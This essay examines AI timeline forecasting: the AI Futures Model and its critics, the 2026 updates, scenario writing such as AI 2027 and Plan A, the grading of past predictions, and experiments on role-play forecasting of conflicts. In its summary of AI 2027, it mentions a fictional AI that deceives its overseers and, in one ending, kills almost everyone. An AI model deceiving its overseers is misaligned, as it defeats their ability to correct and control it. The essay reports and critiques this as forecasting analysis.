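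The AI Futures Model relies on guesses about what time horizon an automated coder needs, whether later doublings of the horizon will be easier than earlier ones, and how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. The 90 per cent range for that speedup is 2 to about 200 times. Estimates of the value of research taste also become guesswork beyond the human range, because no researcher has ever had taste at that level. If three standard deviations of taste multiply a researcher's value by 3.7, nine would multiply it by about 50.

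The forecaster chooses probability distributions for these quantities and how they are correlated, and each run samples from them. Lifland linked how fast coding improves to how fast taste improves, so runs that automate coding early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier takeoff model in 17 per cent of all his runs, and in about 35 per cent of those that automated coding by 2027. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

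Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) reports that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined.

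Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. When AI has automated a fraction *f* of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f), or by 2 when *f* is 50 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Although AI never automates all research tasks in this model, the median run passes 99 per cent in 2032. Kwa could push that date beyond 2036 only by assuming both that ideas rapidly become harder to find and that gains in capability translate slowly into automation.

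This is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the larger model. It is not an independent check, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from educated guesses, other models and conversations. He spent about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact dates. He also thinks a test against past data is probably not feasible, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

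### The earlier model and its critic

The December model replaced a model the group published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a written scenario. The earlier model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. Later in 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the earlier model after reading both its code and its explanation.

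titotal's main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent of the probability. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the doublings there could ever be fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever its starting value. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved back to 2035, but the single most likely date still fell in mid-2026. The forecasters had also entered the 10 per cent as a fixed number, although few inputs mattered more.

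The reasons for choosing this curve seemed weak to titotal, and one supported the opposite conclusion. The forecasters had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth. The alternative curve was labelled "exponential" but was not, because the code added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to both curves.

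titotal then ran the equation for that speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in software by only 3 to 30 per cent.

In another test, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data therefore did little to constrain the forecast, and titotal argued that a model with more parameters than either curve needed much better evidence to justify them.

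titotal also criticized how the group presented its work. A graph that the group had shared as its prediction did not come from the model. The group had also described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still maintained that the explanation was misleading. titotal ended the critique by advising people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, which is roughly the advice an RDM analyst would give.

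Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and awarded a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped the argument about release delays, and accepted that the benchmark step might not belong. They disagreed that forecasters should leave out a process because they have no data on it, since some of the most important processes have none. They also thought it reasonable to adjust a fitted curve by judgement. Without the accelerating curve, they said, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10 per cent. They considered the model the least bad one available and asked what critics would use instead.

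That is a fair question to ask anyone who has to plan, but even the least bad model can give unreliable dates. A commenter objected that if the answer is very sensitive to the parameters, and the forecasters pick the parameters that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the group had used the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning and had not generated the story from them. On Bankes's view, this is a respectable use of a model. But readers who thought the story's dates came from the forecasts would have trusted those dates too much.

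The December 2025 model predicts the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model did. With median parameters and accelerating time horizons, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research before full automation, the part of the old model that titotal had run backwards. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that made the early speed-up too large. New parameter estimates account for about one more year, slower growth in compute and staff for another, and the need for compute to run experiments for the last. The group says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

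The December model kept the accelerating curve, although forecasters now sample its strength and users can switch it off. When Kokotajlo replaced it with a plain exponential and left his other parameters alone, the model's date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. So titotal's central objection, that the date depends heavily on the shape of a curve nobody can yet measure, still applied.

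### The 2026 updates

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

New data account for part of the change. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement required this reduction. It removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that is roughly six months of a total shift of about a year and a half.

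In August the AI Futures Project began relying less on time horizons. Its forecasters conceded that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. They added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and another, which they prefer, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

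A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of "uplift minus one" at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This projects that the automated coder will arrive in about May 2028, 21 months after August 2026.

Even present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and METR thought the study's figures were too low. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If the other two numbers stay the same, a present uplift of 4 moves the date up to autumn 2027, while 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

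All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The three methods also estimate the same quantity, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. Everything after that milestone comes from the same equations, so the agreement provides no evidence about the speed of takeoff.

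Overall, the August forecasts placed the arrival of the automated coder slightly earlier than the April forecasts had. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecasts with the group for the first time, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60 per cent. The modelled takeoff became somewhat slower because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better methods. The previous version applied such improvements immediately, which made very fast takeoffs too common.

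Few of these revisions tested the takeoff half of the model. In December Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that he did not expect much evidence about takeoff within a year. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of the parameters.

### As fast as technically feasible

A good part of the published takeoff forecast comes from adjustments the forecasters made outside the model's equations. They know that the model omits shortages of training data, which could slow progress, and AI that designs and manufactures chips or automates the wider economy, which could shorten a takeoff. In December, mainly because of the second omission, Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 per cent, rather than the model's 43. Halstead made cruder corrections in August.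 In most of his runs he capped the takeoff at a randomly chosen two, five or ten years, and in a quarter of them he imposed a minimum of six months to allow for delays that nobody has thought of.

The forecasts also exclude deliberate slowdowns. Before August, the group had not settled whether to forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody interfered. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Kwa makes the same exception, expecting any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody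 deliberately slows it.

Stating the condition is an improvement, since readers of the December and April forecasts could not know which question each forecaster had answered. It also makes the forecast harder to check. If the model gives a median of mid-2028, a government halts training in 2027, and the automated coder arrives in 2030, the arrival date would not show whether the forecast was right. Someone would have to estimate when the coder would have arrived without the halt.

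Looking only at cases without intervention would not solve the problem, because fast progress is more likely to provoke intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all takeoffs are fast, and that governments halt 60 per cent of the fast ones and 10 per cent of the slow ones. Of every 100 takeoffs, 20 fast and 45 slow ones then continue. Only 31 per cent of these are fast, so an accurate forecast of 50 per cent would seem to overstate the chance of a fast takeoff.

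Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but they want several, to show how the path of AI changes under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. They call for independent institutions to stress-test influential takeoff models and compare predictions with outcomes. So far, much of that work on this model and its predecessor has come from volunteers such as titotal and from a METR employee who spent 15 hours on it.

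Analysts can already use the AI Futures Model to answer some of the questions Sarma and colleagues have in mind. Since August it has simulated the training of the leading AI explicitly, partly so that users can estimate the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. In the hospital case, the health minister's analyst could enter a three-month halt and see how far the milestone dates move. She would have to decide for herself when the halt begins and whether the rival company joins it.

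This supports the expectation that scenario generators hold people's decisions fixed, including the company's. The model fixes how the company divides its compute between training, experiments and AI coders, which is a business decision. It also leaves out how the company and the government might respond if research suddenly accelerated. A real company would probably move more chips to experiments, and a government might try to stop the acceleration.

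## AI 2027 and other written scenarios

Anyone who writes a story about the future of AI has to decide how companies and governments react when AI research speeds up, because readers will want to know what they did. *AI 2027* follows one sequence of events that splits into two endings. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with hundreds of combinations of conditions and ended with five narratives. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what its writers think governments should do.

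### One path to a fork

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI assistants. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research into one national effort. By April 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and China has stolen one of the company's earlier models. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story splits into two endings when the people overseeing OpenBrain see evidence that its newest AI is deceiving them and must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

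The forecasters wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style. This procedure produced the racing ending. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so readers have less reason to treat that ending as a forecast.

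Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation. When they published it, 2027 was their modal year for superintelligence, the single most likely one, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they did not mean that superintelligence would probably exist by the end of 2027. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives it an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she gives an 82 per cent chance to years other than 2027.

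Many readers carelessly missed the distinction, though the year in the story's title made it easy to miss, and the group added a note about it in November 2025. When Kokotajlo gave later dates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated this as the end of the forecast in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and reported that a White House adviser felt misled.

The AI Futures Project trusts the later chapters of AI 2027 least. It starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because, according to its *About Us* page, that is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, major governments would consider extreme moves. The later chapters include most of the takeoff and both endings, the parts that made the story famous.

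One reason to take AI 2027 seriously is that an earlier story by Kokotajlo got several things right. *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also lists some misses. The chip controls came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. That is still an impressive record for one story, but people remember it because it did well and have forgotten most of the other stories written in 2021.

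### Nine questions and 512 answers

General morphological analysis, developed by the astronomer Fritz Zwicky in the 1940s, is a more systematic way to arrive at a story. An analyst lists the conditions that matter, gives each a few possible values, and generates every combination. Ten conditions with four values each produce 1,048,576 combinations, too many to review one by one. But there are only 45 pairs of conditions, and so 720 pairs of values, to check. The analyst decides whether the two values in each pair can coexist, and deletes every combination that contains an impossible pair.

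The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its results more simply, sorting futures by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings, rather than the four that two such variables would normally give, because the Centre's researchers started from nine conditions.

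The researchers listed 25 candidates, kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded the sets they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

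Some of the discarding was based on logic, but much of it was based on judgement. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in any future where AI had not automated AI research, because it judged that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without very rapid gains. Fixing two of the nine answers leaves 2⁷ combinations of the others, so this assumption removed 128 of the 512 futures. A policymaker might most want to explore how governments react to technology, which is what the assumption is about. Governments sometimes act on what they expect AI to do. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when AI was automating hardly any research.

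The researchers also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. They did so because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they thought such futures unlikely. This is reasonable for scenarios meant to test policies, but it means that the share that end badly, like the share of failed runs in RDM, is not a probability. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it.

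In *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023), Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey asked specialists from the public and private sectors to rate possible conditions of advanced AI for likelihood and impact, and built scenarios from these conditions. The specialists were less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting systems, and they were particularly concerned about AI that seeks influence.

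Readers can learn from the ratings which building blocks experts take seriously, which they cannot learn from the Centre's stories. But the odds of a combination cannot be worked out from the odds of each condition alone. Suppose experts give a fast takeoff and an international agreement a 30 per cent chance each. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9 per cent. If a fast takeoff would leave diplomats no time, the chance of both might be 2 per cent, and if it would frighten them into signing, 20 per cent. An analyst has to understand how governments would respond before she can choose between these numbers.

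*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), similarly combines six uncertainties into five narratives. Such sets cover more possibilities than a single story like *AI 2027*, but they are not always independent of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own.

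Unlike the AI Futures Model, the Centre's scenarios use numbers chosen to suit the stories. Its researchers assumed that the compute in the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Takeoff. These figures make the scenarios easier to compare, but they aren't evidence that any of them will happen.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published another scenario, called Plan A. Its *AI 2040* announcement calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one its writers think plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. The two countries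 jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

*AI 2027*'s successor proposes a plan rather than making a forecast, so it will not have been wrong if the two governments never sign such a deal. Critics have to ask whether the plan would work if governments tried it, and whether they could be brought to try it. The story can help with the first question by setting out the steps in enough detail for an engineer or a diplomat to find any that would fail. It helps less with the second, because the writers decide what both governments do.

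To one reader who commented on the announcement, the story seemed to assume that by 2028 political leaders would see AI much as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from rivalry with China. He thought most politicians treated AI and China as unrelated subjects. He also noticed that the story left out one drastic option, a US government takeover of the AI companies, which he thought an angry public might well reward. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader wondered who such scenarios are for, since policymakers would find much of the piece too strange to be persuasive.

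Plan A shows the policy working in a single future. An RDM analyst would also ask what happens if one side hides a data centre, or if superintelligence would have arrived in 2028 instead of 2030.

### Marking the predictions

Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, anyone can compare it with events. The AI Futures Project did so in early 2026. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each numerical result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, OpenBrain's valuation reached $500 billion about two months later. OpenAI's took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

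The table gives some of the results from this grading and from a second one in August 2026.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
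| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | under way | no sign of it |

The graders put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. The graders thought compute a poorer guide to AI progress than more direct measures of ability, so they averaged within categories first and then across them to give compute less weight. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The graders' choice of a method that lowered their own score is some evidence of good faith.

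The graders then used the score to correct the forecast. The story's takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in compute and staff to slow down, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method helps only if events follow the same course as the story at a different speed.

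By August the score had risen. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, depending on the measures and the averaging, and uses 75 per cent as its working figure. The two scores are hard to compare because the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly gone well.

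One low score arose largely because the graders later lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they put the speedup at 1.3 at publication and predicted 1.6 a year later, but now believe that it was 1.05 and has since reached 1.35. The speedup has risen by 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the old starting point the rise is only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the prediction. The graders' actual score for this measure was also 17 per cent, and one of them, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, attributed it mostly to such a revision.

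The grading of the written passages is looser. The graders marked one passage correct although they conceded it was already true when they published it. They also accepted a prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", though one reader objected that he had taken this to mean daily or weekly. None of this suggests dishonesty, since the group published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and their outcomes. But the same people wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count, decided what the vague ones had meant and estimated several of the answers. An outside grader using rules fixed in April 2025 would have been more convincing.

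The largest miss in the written passages is a decision by China's leader. The graders considered the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. In the next chapter, China's leader commits the country to the AI race and brings its companies together. The graders admit that they have no expertise on China, but they think they would have heard if this had happened. One miss is weak evidence, but this one is unsurprising, because the forecasters had no trend to extend, as they did for revenue or compute, when predicting when a head of government would change his mind.

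The graders have not reached the takeoff either. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the story's claims about whether AI shares its makers' goals, because a claim that a model is well-behaved looks correct until something goes seriously wrong. The conflict between the two endings depends on those claims.

More recent evidence is mixed. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a later update from the AI Futures Project, which responds to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project says that, if so, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.3 would put Anthropic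 behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain reached 1.5 by early 2026.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate concerned Anthropic alone, so both could be right about the companies they studied. In that case, it would make little sense to place the whole industry at one point on the scenario's timeline.

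### Why detail persuades

Every uncertain event in a story lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Marcus applies this to *AI 2027*, whose story he thinks is conceivable but vastly less likely than some other course of events. Kokotajlo and Lifland would agree with him about the exact story. Lifland told AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, and that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

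Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it seem more likely to readers, even though it cannot make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

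In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes a related effect among political experts. He asked people to estimate the chances of several futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and had them work through scenarios of how each could happen. As they broke each broad possibility into more specific ones, they found more ways for it to happen and raised its probability without lowering the others to match. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every case, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but the total was well over one. Open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters in Tetlock's other work, were the most susceptible, probably because they were good at imagining how each future might happen.

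The same could easily happen to someone who reads the Centre's ten endings. Because each is well told, she may give each a chance of about 15 per cent. Those chances add up to 150 per cent, even before she allows for any future the Centre left out. If she reads only *AI 2027*, she risks giving one path most of her attention and forgetting the rest.

The experiments do not show that scenarios always make forecasts worse. In Tetlock's case the status quo survived, so anyone who had raised the odds of a break-up became less accurate. Raising the odds of change may help people who have underestimated it. AI progress recently accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had given about a 4 per cent chance, and a reader who found *AI 2027* too convincing may have been less surprised than he was. That would have been luck, though, because a scenario raises the probability readers assign to whatever the writer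 chose to describe.

### What a distribution leaves out

The best argument for writing a scenario anyway is that the writer has to answer questions that a probability distribution can leave out. A forecaster can give the automated coder a median date of 2028 without considering where the company will keep it. A writer who has described a system that speeds up research by 50 per cent has to ask what a rival would do to get it. *AI 2027* estimates that if China stole OpenBrain's model in early 2026, China's research would speed up by nearly 50 per cent, and that OpenBrain's security would stop capable hackers only if the attack was a low priority for them. Better AI therefore makes theft more rewarding, and successful theft shortens the lead that would have let the company slow down.

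A security official can act on that finding whether or not the theft happens, and without believing the scenario's 2027 date or either of its endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war. They call the task impossible but still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan.

Concrete stories also give critics specific claims to challenge. The comment about nationalising the AI companies was possible because Plan A sets out who owns what and when. A probability of success alone would have hidden another omission in *AI 2040*. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of its writers agreed with a critic that it may be very difficult to make AI wise enough to take over the remaining problems, as the epilogue requires, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

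This defence supports using stories to find questions, but *AI 2027* has the more ambitious stated goal of accuracy. Reading several stories by people who disagree helps. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for each high-quality rival scenario, and one early contributor, David Abecassis, wrote a different branch of *AI 2027*.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided what China's leader would do. A rival author would make him choose differently, so writing more scenarios will not settle what the people in them would do.

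## Acting out real conflicts to forecast decisions

In simulated interaction, a forecaster asks several people to act out the parties to a conflict, such as a leader and his opponents, and takes the outcome as the forecast. This way, the forecaster doesn't have to decide alone what the leader would do. Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, used real conflicts to test how often such forecasts are right.

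*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, an electricity company, tried to predict how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading. Their behavior differed so much from how they thought a market should work that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the simulation had correctly predicted what happened, and that the company had suffered for ignoring it. People tend to remember stories like this because the forecast came true, so Green set out to count the failures as well.

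### A nurses' strike in a lecture theatre

Green gave three groups the same written material. The first group, the unaided judges, were mostly students who read about a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a fixed list. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices, did the same by email. The third group, also mostly students, acted out the conflict. Green disguised the names in most of the conflicts and discarded forecasts from people who identified the real case.

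In one conflict, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group of role players had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their roles and then the description of the dispute, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The two sides then arranged their own meetings, but had to accept the mediator if they had not settled within 30 minutes. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. Afterwards, each player recorded which of the three listed decisions the group had reached.

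The decision matched the real one in 18 of the 22 groups (82 per cent). Half of the 14 game theorists got it right. Two of the groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither reached agreement after an hour and a half of arguing, but both chose the real outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended. Their answers were partly judgements, though they had just acted out the negotiation.

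### The results

Across the six conflicts in the 2002 study, on average 28 per cent of unaided forecasts were correct, compared with 37 per cent of the game theorists' and 64 per cent of the role-players'. In one of the conflicts, a drug company's board had to decide whether to withdraw a dangerous drug. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, who had run many of the earlier role-play experiments, left this case out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) because the board never met the regulator, so the opposing sides did not interact. In the other five conflicts, 27 per cent of unaided forecasts were correct, 28 per cent of the game theorists' and 61 per cent of the role-players', while a random choice from the lists would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

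Leaving out a case after the results are known is usually a bad sign, and here it removed the game theorists' whole advantage over the students. But role-play did far better with or without that case.

Some commentators thought that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasting studies. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in all eight conflicts.

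| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay claim | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
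| Employee's complaint about her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The Euphrates dispute is the closest of these conflicts to a crisis between governments. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq threatened to bomb it, and both countries massed troops on the border. Syria agreed to release more water in nine of the ten simulations, as it did in reality.

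When Green took the most common outcome of the simulations as a single forecast for each conflict, that forecast was right in seven of the eight. The game theorists' most common choice was right in three. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for simulated interaction.

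Neither experience nor more time on the task made the game theorists' forecasts more accurate. Experts on conflict did little better. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from such experts and found them hardly more accurate than those of novices. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 per cent of the experts' high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones.

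### Why acting might beat thinking

Armstrong (2001) argues in *Role Playing* that people can't work out several rounds of action and reaction in their heads. If one side makes an offer, a forecaster has to predict the other side's reply, the first side's response to that reply, and so on until they reach a decision. As with the events in a written scenario, each extra move lowers her chance of getting the whole sequence right, though she may still get the final decision right by luck. Role-players don't have to predict the sequence, because each only has to respond to what the others have just done.

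Two experiments support this explanation. Armstrong gave 48 pairs the role descriptions for the artists' sit-in or the supermarket plan and asked them to discuss the case from the parties' points of view before forecasting. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and second-year students to imagine themselves in each party's position in nine conflicts. This did not make their forecasts more accurate, while groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

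The drug company's board fits the explanation less well. Its members faced no opponent, yet 76 per cent of the 83 groups that played the board chose to keep selling the drug and fight a ban, as the real board had. When Armstrong asked people what they would do as individuals, only 2 per cent chose this. In another researcher's version, 39 per cent of people who voted alone as a board member wanted to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met chose to. Roles and group discussion can evidently change decisions even without an adversary.

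Armstrong expects role-play to help most when two parties are in conflict over a large change, and less when there are many parties. From 1936 to 1984, students at an American university held mock conventions to predict presidential nominees. They were right eight times out of 12, the same as the opinion polls. Role-play may therefore be less useful for forecasting how several governments, a dozen AI companies and a legislature would respond to a takeoff.

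### How far to trust the 62 per cent

Green ran 105 simulations of only eight conflicts. If the simulations were independent tests of the method, its accuracy would be between about 53 and 71 per cent, allowing for sampling error. But accuracy varied from 29 to 90 per cent between conflicts, so the number of conflicts matters more than the number of simulations. Treating the eight as a random sample of similar disputes widens the range to roughly 45 to 79 per cent, and even the bottom of that range is well above chance. However, the eight were not a random sample. Researchers who pick past conflicts may favour those with surprising endings, which would make unaided judges look worse than they are.

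Green checked for a related bias by dividing the conflicts into those the game theorists had found easy and those they had found hard. Role-play reduced their error by 49 per cent in the easy conflicts and 45 per cent in the hard ones, so its advantage didn't come only from the hard ones. The check helps, but it covers only the conflicts he had already chosen.

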